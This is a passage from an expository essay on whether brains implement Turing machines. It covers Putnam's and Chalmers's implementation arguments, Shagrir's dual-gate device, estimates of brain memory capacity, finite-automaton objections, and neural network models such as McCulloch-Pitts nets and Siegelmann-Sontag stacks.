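Chalmers requires the physical transitions to be causal as well as reliable, so each physical state must cause the next. This is another reason to exclude the rock, since the sun, not the rock's earlier temperature, makes it warmer. Putnam's proof has the same problem, because slightly different weather at 12:03 could have put the rock into a state with no label.

The proof also matches the rock to only one run of the automaton. Suppose the automaton has a third state, C, and a rule that A follows C. The sequence ABABABA never reaches C, so no physical state of the rock stands for C, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that rule.

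Chalmers then showed that Putnam could easily repair both faults. The object needs a clock, which is a part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, which is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Each physical state is then a pair of numbers, the clock reading followed by the dial setting. With the dial at 1, the states (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and so on represent A, B, A and so on. With the dial at 2, the states (1,2), (2,2), (3,2) represent C, A, B. If someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, the object would have gone from C to A, as the rule requires. Chalmers extended this method to prove that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

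Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because any object with a clock and a dial implements all of them. A clock and a dial are no longer enough when inputs let the sequence of states branch. But if an object has a dial and also records every input it receives, each possible history leaves it in a different physical state, and someone can label that state with the one the automaton would have reached. The object then implements every automaton that shares its outward behaviour. In Chalmers's example, two people who behaved alike would implement the same automata as long as each carried a dial and a video camera.

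These tricks work because the states of an ordinary finite automaton have no parts. Chalmers therefore introduced combinatorial-state automata, in which every state is a list of components. A rule for each component determines its next value from the current values of all the components and any inputs. A physical system implements such an automaton only if a distinct physical region stands for each component and the causal transitions hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

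The five-square adding machine from the first section shows the difference. As a finite automaton, it has 640 working states with no internal structure. As a combinatorial-state automaton, it has seven components: the five squares, the internal state and the head position. To implement the combinatorial-state automaton, an object must have seven parts that can vary independently, and the changes in each part must depend on the others as the rule table prescribes.

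An object that imitated this structure by keeping records would need to store its whole previous state in every part. With three components, the records would grow at least threefold at each step. After 100 steps they would be at least 5 × 10^47 times their original length, and the object would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers concluded that no physically possible system could implement a complex automaton in this way, but he was troubled that one could do so in principle and thought his account needed a further condition.

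The moth circuit passes Chalmers's test for implementing a small automaton. Its ear and the circuitry that drives its wings are separate parts. If an experimenter made the ear's neurons fire rapidly in silence and the moth took evasive action, that would be good evidence that the firing causes the response. The circuit fails the test for implementing WordStar because it has far too few parts with the right dependencies.

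Chalmers himself worried that the requirement for distinct regions may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory can store the same item in different places at different times. The brain may pose a similar problem if the same neurons help store many things. But some requirement of independence is necessary, because without it the labelling tricks work again.

Chalmers holds that whether an object implements a given automaton is an objective matter. A brain may implement different automata at different levels of detail, so an observer can choose among several true descriptions, but cannot make a false one true. In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Preston defends a milder version of Searle's view. He accepts that computers literally compute, but holds that they do so because someone has assigned labels to their internal states.

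The dispute with Searle is partly about the word "computation". He allowed that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a running program, but he denied that it would be computation without a user, just as a chair-shaped object in nature functions as a chair only when someone treats it as one. But if researchers showed that such a pattern matched the causal relations in the brain and held for other inputs, they would have answered most of the question of whether the brain implements the program, even if they didn't call the pattern computation.

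### One device, two computations

Even when the causes match, the physical facts may fit more than one computation. Shagrir describes an electronic device with two inputs. It emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 1 means above 5 volts | If 1 means above 2.5 volts |
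|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| 1 and 8 | 3 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 8 and 1 | 3 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If the boundary between 0 and 1 is set at 5 volts, the device is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the boundary is set at 2.5 volts, the same device is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Both descriptions hold for all inputs and match how the device's inputs cause its outputs. Shagrir argues that one could build large machines from such devices, and that each machine would implement two different complex computations at once.

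A neuroscientist who divides firing rates into "low" and "high" could face the same difficulty, because moving the boundary might change which computation the circuit seems to perform. According to Shagrir, Scheutz later proposed grouping states only in ways already used in an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. This would prevent arbitrary groupings like Putnam's, but it would not obviously settle the choice between 2.5 and 5 volts.

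### States that reveal too much

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a stricter condition in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). On their "robust mapping account", every computational state must have corresponding physical states, and the physical transitions must match the computational ones. Each physical state must also carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for.

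The rock fails this condition. Its temperature shows whether the automaton is in state 0 for the first or second time, which the label 0 alone does not show. A temperature of T + 2, for example, means that the automaton has reached the second 0. The temperature carries this extra information because the labelling used it to count the steps.

The same condition also excludes cleverer constructions. In a review of Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Kersten (2026) reports that Anderson and Piccinini use it to reject an argument, based on one by Chalmers, that every object performs every computation. The condition would exclude a clock and dial because the clock reading reveals how many steps have passed. A record of past inputs likewise reveals much more than the automaton's current state.

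Shagrir's device also seems to fail the condition, whether it is read as an OR gate or an AND gate. If it is an OR gate, an output of 1 doesn't show whether one input was 1 or both were, but an output of 8 volts shows that both were. If it is an AND gate, an output of 0 doesn't show whether one input was 0 or both were, but an output of 1 volt shows that both were. A description with three values instead of two would avoid this problem, which suggests that the condition can sometimes be used to choose between rival groupings.

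We can test this condition on the moth by grouping all spike rates above some threshold as "loud". If the moth's later behaviour is the same for every rate in the group, the exact rate is irrelevant to the computation, and the grouping may be sound. But if higher rates within the group predict which of the automaton's states comes next, the group is too coarse. The moth might still implement an automaton with more states, or it might implement no automaton at all.

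Anderson and Piccinini grade computational descriptions of physical systems by how many conditions the descriptions meet. In Kersten's summary, a description is weak if only the states and transitions match, robust if the information matches as well, and strong if an agent can also use the system to compute. Ordinary digital computers reach the highest grade. Kersten calls Anderson and Piccinini's book a "clear triumph" but notes that it draws mainly on computer science and engineering, and leaves some doubt about how the account fits the way neuroscientists use computational models.

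### Representation and function

Some philosophers think that matching states and transitions is never enough to make a system compute. According to the semantic account, which Shagrir defends in other work, a physical state can be a computational state only if it represents something. The rock's temperature does not normally represent anything, so the rock does not compute. The moth's spike rate plausibly represents how loud the bat's calls are, or how close the bat is.

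The semantic account depends heavily on what counts as representation. If a state only has to carry information, the rock may compute after all, because its temperature carries information about sunshine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that computability theory does not require symbols to mean anything, and that people who paint pictures or record speeches produce representations but, on most views, are not computing.

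Piccinini's mechanistic account defines computation by function rather than representation. A computing mechanism is a system of organised parts whose function is to turn strings of digits into other strings according to a general rule. A digit is a physical state that the parts treat the same way as every other state of its type. For example, the parts might treat all voltages near 5 volts alike. The parts must also respond to the order of the digits and act at the right times. In a circuit that adds two binary numbers, a digit carried over from one column must reach the next column before the circuit finishes adding that column.

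Because a mechanism can fail to perform its function, this account allows for mistakes. Suppose a faulty calculator returns 5 for 2 + 2. According to a purely causal account, it has correctly computed some function other than addition, while Piccinini would say it has miscomputed addition. The rock can't make such a mistake because it has no function. Digestive systems have functions, but they don't process strings of digits, so they don't compute either.

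Schweizer replies that functions are also interpretations. Engineers give calculators their functions, and he regards purpose in evolution as a human interpretation of purposeless causes. Yet Searle, who asked whether any fact about the brain could make it a computer, accepted it as a fact that hearts pump blood. Biologists routinely distinguish this function from the heart's other effects, such as making noise, and they may be able to do the same for neural circuits.

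The moth circuit probably has the function of helping the moth escape from bats, but its spike rates are not obviously strings of digits, so it may not be a computing mechanism by Piccinini's 2007 definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later versions of the mechanistic account also cover analog computers, which process quantities that can vary continuously.

Maley argues that the brain is literally a computer, and probably an analog one. Under his definition, a physical system computes if it has a mechanism that manipulates representations and responds only to the physical properties that represent something. A digital computer might represent the number 86 as the binary digits 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero for each 0. An analog computer might represent it as 86 volts in one part of a circuit. Changing those voltages in the right way counts as computing,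 but warming the circuit with a hair dryer does not, because the circuit's temperature doesn't represent anything.

The moth's circuit meets this definition if its spike rate represents loudness and its wings respond to that rate. Maley considers the representation analog because the spike rate increases with the loudness it represents. Slide rules are also analog computers, he notes, and people used such devices long before Turing. On his account, the claim that the brain computes could turn out to be false, because the brain's states might not represent anything or its mechanisms might not respond to the right properties.

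His argument depends on the idea of neural representation, and he concedes that neuroscientists should be more precise about what they mean by it. He also excludes machines that follow rules for meaningless symbols, although computer scientists routinely study them. But if he is right, the brain could carry out computations even though it does not work like a Turing machine.

### What a mapping onto a Turing machine would require

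To map a brain process onto a Turing machine specifically, a researcher would therefore have to show more than that the brain computes. The evidence would need to cover at least five things.

1. States. The researcher would have to define groups of neural states in advance, in physical terms, and assign them to the machine's symbols and internal states. Differences within a group should make no difference to the course of the computation. It is a further question whether neural activity divides into discrete states in this way.

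2. Inputs. Some identifiable signals would have to set up the starting string. The researcher would also need to say what puts its symbols in order, which could be their position, the time at which they arrive or some other relation.

3. A control part. Some part of the brain would have to play the role of the machine's internal state. It would need finitely many relevant states, and it would have to follow the same rules wherever on the "tape" the machine was working.

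4. A memory that the control part reads and writes. This would need separate locations, each able to hold any symbol in the alphabet and to keep it until the control part returned. Something would also have to play the role of the head by determining which location matters at each step.

5. Transitions that hold under intervention. The researcher would have to change the states directly and observe what followed, including in combinations that do not normally occur.

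To test the adding machine's first rule, for example, a researcher would put the control part into the condition that stands for state 1 and the scanned location into the condition that stands for 0. The scanned location should then change to 1, the control part should change to state 2, and the location to the right should become the scanned one. Changing a symbol anywhere else should not affect this step. If only the internal state and scanned symbol matter, and the same rules apply at every location, eight tests would cover the whole rule table.

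The moth circuit, as Maley describes it, does not meet these conditions because it has no memory that it writes to and later reads. A person who works through the adder's rules with pencil and paper easily meets them. The paper is the memory, and if a researcher changed a symbol while the person looked away, the calculation would continue from the changed symbol. But this maps the person and the paper together onto a Turing machine. To map the brain alone, the researcher would have to find the memory inside the head.

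## The infinite tape and the brain's finite memory and time

The simplest objection to calling the brain Turing-complete is that a Turing machine has an infinite tape and a brain does not. A Turing machine needs only unbounded memory, since it never fills more than a finite part of its tape. But a brain on its own does not meet this weaker requirement either, because a skull holds a fixed amount of tissue.

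### The finite-automaton objection

Petersson (2005), in *On the relevance of the neurobiological analogue of the finite-state architecture*, gives two arguments for treating the brain as something close to a finite automaton. First, the brain's short-term and long-term memory are both presumably finite. If they are, and if thinking is computation of the standard kind, a finite automaton could perform every cognitive function that the brain performs. Second, even if the brain's quantities vary continuously, noise blurs states that lie very close together, so a bounded range contains only finitely many distinguishable states.

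The standard example of a task no finite automaton can do is recognising strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, for every n. The proof is the same as for the two blocks of 1s discussed earlier. Two different numbers of a's must leave the machine in the same state, so it cannot determine how many b's should follow. A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack added, can do the task by putting a marker on the stack for each a and removing one for each b. But niplav points out that people are not pushdown automata either, because the stack would have to be infinitely deep.

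Nested sentences have a similar pattern. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit escaped" has three nouns followed by their three verbs in reverse order. English grammar seems to allow nesting to any depth, so linguists commonly hold that finite automata are too weak to describe the syntax of natural languages. Petersson replies that unlimited nesting is not characteristic of human performance. Many readers have to read the mouse sentence twice, and few could follow one with six nouns.

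However, the proof does not explain why people fail so early. An automaton can handle every n from 1 to m with 2m + 2 states, so each extra bit of memory roughly doubles m. With 64 bits, it could handle blocks of about 9 × 10^18 letters, and reading the a's alone at one letter per second would take about 290 billion years. Someone who loses track after three nouns must be hitting some other limit, such as the way short-term memory works.

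Other tasks use up memory much faster. To check whether the second half of a long string repeats the first, a machine has to store the whole first half. A machine with N bits of memory must fail on some strings whose halves are N + 1 binary digits long, by the same argument as before. This is a better test of what a finite memory rules out, though the length at which a brain would fail depends on how much it can store.

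### Halting within 2^N steps

The halting problem can also be solved for any machine with a fixed memory, as it could for the adder confined to five squares. If N bits are enough to describe the machine's entire configuration, it has at most 2^N configurations. If it runs for 2^N steps without halting, it must have repeated one and will loop forever.

A larger machine can therefore determine whether the smaller one halts. The blog post *Are you a Turing Machine?* (2019) describes doing this by simulating the smaller machine and listing every state it has been in, which would take about 2^N bits of memory. But the larger machine needs only about 2N bits, half to hold the current configuration and half to count the steps. If the count reaches 2^N, the smaller machine will never halt.

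Time is a bigger problem than memory. A machine with only 100 bits has about 10^30 configurations, and checking a billion of them per second could take 40 trillion years. The halting function for such machines is computable, but this method is too slow to use in practice.

The argument also assumes that the machine is deterministic and receives no new inputs. A brain receives inputs constantly, so it could return to an earlier state and then act differently because its inputs had changed. To apply the argument, we would have to hold the inputs fixed or count the surroundings as part of the machine. If chance affects the steps, a repeated state no longer guarantees a loop, but a larger machine given the probability of each step could still calculate how likely the system is to halt.

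*Are you a Turing Machine?* concludes that a brain is much less powerful than a Turing machine, and that some larger device could in principle compute the brain's halting function. It also claims that people can never fully understand their own brains, because no computer can compute its own halting function. This does not follow, because an engineer can understand how a computer works without being able to predict whether every possible program will halt on it, and neuroscientists could understand the brain in the same sense.

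### How much a brain can store

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of its number of possible states. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 binary digits, which gives roughly 10^50,000 states. He reported estimates for the brain of between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits and favoured the lower ones. He thought most of this storage probably held visual impressions and only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking.

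Current estimates of the brain's memory capacity start from synapses, the junctions between neurons, whose strengths change with experience. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. They examined 288 dendritic spines, small bulges on which synapses form, in one area of the hippocampus. The size of a spine's head is closely related to the strength of its synapse.

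The team needed to know how large a difference in size is meaningful. They compared ten pairs of spines, each pair on the same branch of one neuron and receiving signals from the same fibre of another. Because the two spines in a pair had presumably been active at the same times, the difference in their sizes measured the brain's imprecision. Using this imprecision as the width of each size category, the team could distinguish 24 sizes. If all 24 were equally common, a synapse would store log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The actual distribution gave 4.1 bits.

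These figures come from a small sample, and the number of sizes has a standard error of more than five. In *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, Karbowski and Urban (2023) used published data from several mammals and brain regions and found only 2 to 3 bits in a spine's volume or surface area. Such results depend on how large a change in size must be to count as more than noise.

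The number of synapses is also uncertain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain and a more precise figure of 164 trillion for the neocortex. Multiplying the lowest count by 2 bits per synapse and the highest by 4.6 gives a total of between 2 × 10^14 and 4.6 × 10^15 bits.

*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) estimates the brain's memory capacity at 2.8 × 10^15 bits and argues that this is too little, because a brain that worked as a digital computer would need 9.46 × 10^15. But this shortfall, a factor of about three, is smaller than the tenfold difference between estimates of the number of synapses. A device with too little memory would also still be digital.

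The brain may also store information outside its synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, notes that most spines in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, although memories can last much longer, and suggests that the machinery that reads genes also stores memories. If so, estimates based on synapses could be far too low. They also leave out the brain's momentary electrical activity, which is part of its state.

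Physics provides a ceiling that does not depend on where the memories are. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper limit on the information in any region of radius R that contains total energy E:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a brain of 1.4 kilograms inside a sphere of radius 7 centimetres, with E equal to its mass times c², the limit is about 2.5 × 10^42 bits. A looser limit depends only on the area of the surrounding surface. *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026) calculates this limit as 8 × 10^67 bits for a surface the size of a brain, and comments that it is too far above the number of synapses to settle anything.

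| Basis of the estimate | Bits | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's lower figure | 10^10 | about 10^(3 × 10^9) |
| Synapses, lowest figures | 2 × 10^14 | about 10^(6 × 10^13) |
| Turing's upper figure | 10^15 | about 10^(3 × 10^14) |
| Synapses, highest figures | 4.6 × 10^15 | about 10^(1.4 × 10^15) |
| Bekenstein's limit | 2.5 × 10^42 | about 10^(7.5 × 10^41) |

For 10^15 bits, writing out the number of states in ordinary digits would fill about 200 billion sheets of paper, with 1,500 digits on each. Still, every number in the table is finite, which is enough to support the objection. A brain on its own is at most a finite automaton, and better measurements of synapses will not change that.

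### Laptops and rule tables

The same reasoning applies to every computer ever built. Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, notes that a Turing machine can compute more than a Cray supercomputer because the Cray's memory and speed are limited. If finite memory shows that the brain is not a computer, it also shows that a Cray is not one. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the objection to set brains apart from machines, but it does not show that brains are Turing-complete, only that brains and physical computers share these limits.

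A Turing machine's tape is infinite, but its rule table and set of internal states are finite. Petersson explains that these are finite in every standard type of machine, and that a finite automaton could choose the next internal state in any of them. The types differ in the memory available to this finite control.

| Type of machine | Memory besides its internal states |
|---|---|
| Finite automaton | None |
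| Pushdown automaton | Unlimited stack, with access only to the top |
| Linear-bounded automaton | Limited to a fixed multiple of the length of the input |
| Turing machine | Unlimited, with access to any part |

So a finite brain could not be a whole Turing machine, but it could be the control part of one, which can be very small. Copeland mentions a universal Turing machine, designed by Marvin Minsky, that has four symbols and only 28 instructions. Each instruction specifies a symbol to write (2 bits), a direction (1 bit), and one of seven next states or a halt (3 bits). The whole rule table takes 168 bits, which a person could memorise in an afternoon.

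Turing treated unlimited memory in the same way. He wrote in 1950 that most actual digital computers have only a finite store, but that "we can imagine more and more being added as required". This leaves open whether anything could serve as an expandable store for a brain.

### A person with paper

Paper is the obvious candidate for the tape. In a 1948 report, Turing called a person who carries out written rules a "paper machine", and said that someone with paper, pencil, an eraser and strict discipline is in effect a universal machine. In his 1936 analysis of a clerk, he had already treated the person as the control and the paper as the tape.

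A person who tries to count a very long string of a's and b's mentally will eventually lose track. With the string on paper, the same person can cross off the letters in pairs, as a Turing machine would, and has to remember only which letter to look for next. This method works for blocks of any length without requiring the person to remember more.

The psychologist Andrew Wells turned this arrangement into a general theory of the mind in his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *The External Tape Hypothesis*. He compares the brain to the control of a Turing machine and the environment to its tape. He objected to a common form of computational psychology that places the whole machine inside the head, with the tape as an internal memory for symbols. On his reading, Turing's tape stood for something outside the person from the start.

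The hypothesis requires only a finite brain, which answers the finite-memory objection. It is most convincing for work on paper, where the symbols are easy to identify and a person can read and change them. It is much less clear what the symbols would be when someone walks through a wood or catches a ball. Wells tried to extend his account to such cases using James Gibson's concept of affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer an animal. But an affordance such as a gap wide enough to walk through is not obviously a symbol from a finite alphabet, and walking through it does not obviously write a symbol. The theory may therefore describe arithmetic well but not most of what brains do.

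*From Analog to Digital Computing* (2022) describes the mammalian brain as an analog device and concludes that brains are not digital computers. But it speculates that writing, a recent invention, may be slowly turning the human brain into a "genuine (slow) Turing machine". Writing lets people follow much longer sequences of exact steps than they otherwise could. However, learning to write doesn't give the brain itself an extendable memory, so if literate people are closer to being Turing machines, it is because they can use a page.

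### Paper, addresses and mistakes

A critic can reply that a brain with a warehouse of paper is a different system from a brain alone. This is correct, but the paper only adds capacity. A blank sheet contains no information about the calculation, and whoever delivers the paper need not know what it is for. The person supplies all the rules and does all the reasoning.

Another objection is that a growing store needs ever longer addresses. If the person numbers the sheets, the numbers eventually become too long to remember, and a finite brain can no longer find the right sheet. Some computers do have a limit of this kind. An example instruction in Turing's 1950 paper has ten digits, including two four-digit addresses. This format can address only 10,000 positions, so instructions could not refer to any memory beyond that.

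A Turing machine avoids the problem because its head moves only one square at a time. A person can do the same with two piles of paper, with one symbol on each sheet. To move right, the person puts the current sheet on top of the left pile and takes the top sheet from the right pile, or a blank one if that pile is empty. To move left, the person does the reverse. The sheets don't need numbers, however tall the piles become. Numbered pages would also work if the person wrote long page numbers on paper and compared them digit by digit.

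The supply of matter is a harder limit. *Are you a Turing Machine?* estimates that the universe contains about 10^80 elementary particles and takes this as the maximum number of bits any real memory could hold. A sufficiently large and dense store of paper would also collapse into a black hole, and spreading it out to prevent this would make distant sheets slower to reach. If the available universe is finite, a person with all the paper in it is still a finite automaton. niplav adds that in such a universe almost all computable strings would be out of reach.

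No physical object could then be Turing-complete in the strict sense. A person with paper is Turing-complete in the looser sense that engineers apply to laptops, but the critic is right that this describes an idealised person rather than an actual one.

People also make mistakes. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that is working properly produces a false statement. An abstract machine cannot, by definition, make errors of functioning, but a clerk can, and the chance of making at least one grows with the number of steps. Suppose the clerk gets one step in a thousand wrong at random. Adding 2 and 3 with the eight-rule adder described earlier takes 14 steps, so the clerk would finish without a mistake about 98.6% of the time. Adding 2,000 and 3,000 takes 10,004 steps, and the clerk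 would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts.

If the clerk does every step three times and accepts the majority result, the error rate per step falls to about three in a million, provided the mistakes are independent. The clerk would then complete the longer sum without error about 97% of the time. Longer calculations would need more repetitions of each step, but the number required grows slowly. Repetition does not help a clerk who has misunderstood a rule, because that clerk will make the same mistake every time. This example also does not show that neurons can correct their own errors in this way. Theorems about noisy networks address that question.

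### Lifespan, speed and feasibility

Turing's definition sets no limit on time or memory, but a real person can complete relatively few steps in a lifetime. A clerk who took one step per second for 100 years, without sleeping, would complete about 3.2 billion steps. A modern processor goes through that many clock cycles in about a second.

A calculation can last longer than one person's lifetime, because a successor can continue it from a note like the ones in Turing's second argument about the clerk. A series of people then carries out the computation, rather than any one brain. This series of successors is another idealisation, like the supply of paper.

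A brain's energy use also limits its speed. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* calculates that a brain running on 20 watts could therefore rewrite at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second. Over a century this comes to about 2 × 10^31 bits, roughly the number of configurations possible with only 104 bits of memory. A brain that stores 10^14 bits or more could therefore visit only a tiny fraction of its possible states. A finite machine must eventually halt or repeat, but no brain will last long enough for this to matter.

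Memory might not run out within a lifetime either. Cook reports an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that people take in and act on about 10 bits per second, averaged over activities such as typing, speaking and solving a Rubik's cube. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, but the brain discards almost all of them. At 10 bits per second, a century without sleep adds up to less than 4 gigabytes, compared with a synaptic storage capacity of roughly 50 terabytes.

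A person checking whether a string repeats itself has to memorise the first half. At 10 bits per second, 10^15 bits of perfectly usable memory would take about three million years to fill, and Turing's lower figure of 10^10 bits would take 32 years. Nobody can memorise a string at this rate for even a day, so the way the brain learns and retrieves information limits people long before its total capacity does.

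How long a task takes also depends on the method. To add one billion to one billion, the adder that uses blocks of 1s would take just over four billion steps, or 127 years at one step per second. A schoolchild can compute the same function in under a minute by writing the numbers in decimal.

For some problems, nobody knows a fast method. One example is finding out whether any selection from a list of 100 whole numbers adds up to a given total. The most obvious method tries every selection, and there are about 10^30 of them. For predicting what people can do, feasibility is therefore usually a better guide than computability. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. niplav asks whether we should treat anything without an efficient method as basically unknowable. That would go too far, since people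 solve small cases of these problems all the time, and a method whose steps grow as the hundredth power of the input's length would count as efficient but be too slow to use.

### Lookup tables and programs

Because a life is finite, a table could describe all of a person's behaviour. The table would list every possible history of inputs up to some maximum length, with the response the person would give to each. The table becomes a finite automaton if we treat each history as a separate state. This works for any finite stretch of behaviour, whatever produced it.

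A lookup table could match even a brain that did something no Turing machine can do. A brain that always knew whether a given Turing machine would halt could still answer only finitely many questions in one lifetime, and some table contains exactly those answers. A Turing machine with that table built into its rules would give the same answers, although we might have no way of finding out which table was the right one. A function is uncomputable only if no single machine gives all of its infinitely many values. The existence of a table therefore doesn't show that the brain works by computation, or that anyone could write a program to reproduce it.

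Such tables are also impossibly large. If a questioner can type any message of 100 characters from a set of 30, there are about 5 × 10^147 possible messages, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Turing mentioned a much simpler trick, a machine that contains a recording of someone reading a sonnet and a switch to turn it on. It would fail if an examiner asked why the poet had chosen a summer's day instead of a spring one. People can give sensible answers to new questions with a brain that weighs 1.4 kilograms. They cannot be looking up each message in a complete list, so the brain must use regularities instead.

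A description of the brain as a finite automaton would leave out those regularities, even if it were true. For the strings of a's and b's discussed earlier, with a limit of 1,000 of each, a finite automaton needs 2,002 states, and a full description lists what happens in every one. A program can do the same thing by adding one to a counter for each a, subtracting one for each b, and checking that the count ends at zero and that no a follows a b. Both descriptions are correct, but only the program makes clear why the states are arranged as they are and what would happen if the counter could go higher.

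The same is true of people. Someone who has learned long multiplication can usually multiply two-digit numbers mentally but not eight-digit ones. With pencil and paper, they can multiply the eight-digit numbers too, without learning a new rule. A list of the brain's states would correctly record that the person fails without paper, but we would have to know the method they had learned to predict that they succeed with paper.

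## Model neural networks that can simulate any Turing machine, and the effect of noise

A person with paper can do the work of a Turing machine because the paper serves as the memory and the brain as the finite control. Whether neurons could do either job is partly a mathematical question. Researchers have proved what several kinds of simplified neural network can compute. Some are less powerful than a finite automaton and others are more powerful than a Turing machine, mainly because the models make different assumptions about memory and noise.

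### On-off neurons

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the oldest of these models in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They assumed that the connections between neurons never change, that a neuron either fires or stays silent, and that the only significant delay is the time a signal takes to cross a synapse. Activity therefore proceeds in steps. A neuron fires if the number of its excitatory synapses that were active just before reaches its threshold, but a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing.

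Such neurons work as logic gates. A neuron with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2 fires only if both inputs fired one step earlier, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 1 it computes "or", and an inhibitory input adds "not". McCulloch and Pitts used these gates to model an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot. In their net, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. A brief touch makes the cold receptor fire once and stop, so the neuron for heat fires.

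The same gates could control a Turing machine, such as the eight-rule adder from the first section. Each of the adder's four working states would have its own neuron, and a scanner would excite one of two more neurons, depending on whether the scanned symbol is 0 or 1. Eight further neurons, each with a threshold of 2, would detect the eight combinations of state and symbol. The detector for state 1 and symbol 0, for example, would excite the neurons that write a 1, move the head right and stand for state 2. With two neurons for writing, two for moving and one for halting, the whole control would need 19 neurons.

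In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a net with a tape, scanners and suitable motor connections can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can, while a net without a tape can compute only some of them. They called this "easily shown" and gave no proof. Many later writers, and McCulloch himself, reported that the two had proved their nets equivalent to Turing machines. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that the 1943 paper proves nothing about what the nets can compute and states that nets without a tape are weaker.

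Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, supplied the missing mathematics for nets without a tape. He found McCulloch and Pitts's treatment of loops obscure and started afresh. Loops let a net remember things indefinitely. A neuron that excites itself, for example, keeps firing once an event sets it off, and so records that the event happened at some time in the past. Still, a net of N neurons has only 2^N patterns of activity, so it is a finite automaton. Kleene also proved the converse, that every finite automaton has an equivalent McCulloch–Pitts net.

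He proved exactly which patterns of input a net can detect. He called them regular events, and computer scientists now call them regular languages. Each is built from descriptions that cover a fixed number of successive moments, using three operations: "this or that", "this, then that", and "this any number of times, then that". For example, a net can detect an odd number of 1s, but not two blocks of 1s of equal length if there is no limit on the length.

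Learning does not necessarily add computational power. Kleene considered synapses that become effective only after the neurons on both sides have fired together. A neuron with r of these has 2^(r+1) states instead of two, which is still finite, so a net of such neurons is also a finite automaton. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, thought that finiteness brought the model closer to a physical machine. They thought this restriction lost little, because very few of the functions that Turing machines can compute come up in practice.

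To match a Turing machine, a network needs unbounded memory. It can have a tape, keep adding neurons, or keep the number of neurons fixed and let their activity levels have more and more digits.

### A stack in a single number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, used units whose activity can be any fraction from 0 to 1. At each step, a unit multiplies the activity of every unit connected to it by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies the function

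σ(x) = 0 if x < 0; x if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1; 1 if x > 1

which cuts off anything outside the range. All the weights are rational numbers, meaning fractions of whole numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that for every Turing machine, some network of this kind simulates it with a fixed number of units and fixed weights.

Their construction replaces the tape with two stacks, which work like the two piles of paper in the previous section. A single unit stores each stack. If b₁ is the top bit, b₂ the bit below it, and so on, the unit's activity is

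q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + (2b₃ + 1)/4³ + …

In base 4, this writes a bit of 0 as the digit 1 and a bit of 1 as the digit 3. An empty stack has the value 0. The network then needs only simple arithmetic to use the stack:

- To read the top bit, it computes σ(4q − 2).
- To push a bit b onto the stack, it changes q to q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- To pop the top bit b, it changes q to 4q − (2b + 1).

Pushing moves every digit one place to the right and puts a new digit in front. Popping removes the front digit and moves the others one place to the left. In the following example, the network pushes 1, 0 and 1, then pops all three.

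| Operation | Stack, top first | q | q in base 4 | 4q − 2 | Top bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| push 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| push 0 | 0 1 | 7/16 | 0.13 | −0.25 | 0 |
| push 1 | 1 0 1 | 55/64 | 0.313 | 1.4375 | 1 |
| pop 1 | 0 1 | 7/16 | 0.13 | −0.25 | 0 |
| pop 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| pop 1 | empty | 0 | 0 | −2 | none |

A separate test tells an empty stack from one with a 0 on top, because σ(4q) is 0 only when the stack is empty.

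The network can read the top bit because the code leaves gaps. However many bits lie underneath, q is less than 1/2 when the top bit is 0 and at least 3/4 when it is 1. So 4q − 2 is either negative or at least 1, and σ turns it into exactly 0 or 1. Ordinary binary has no such gap. The binary fractions 0.0111 and 0.1000 differ in their first digit but are almost equal, and longer strings can be even closer.

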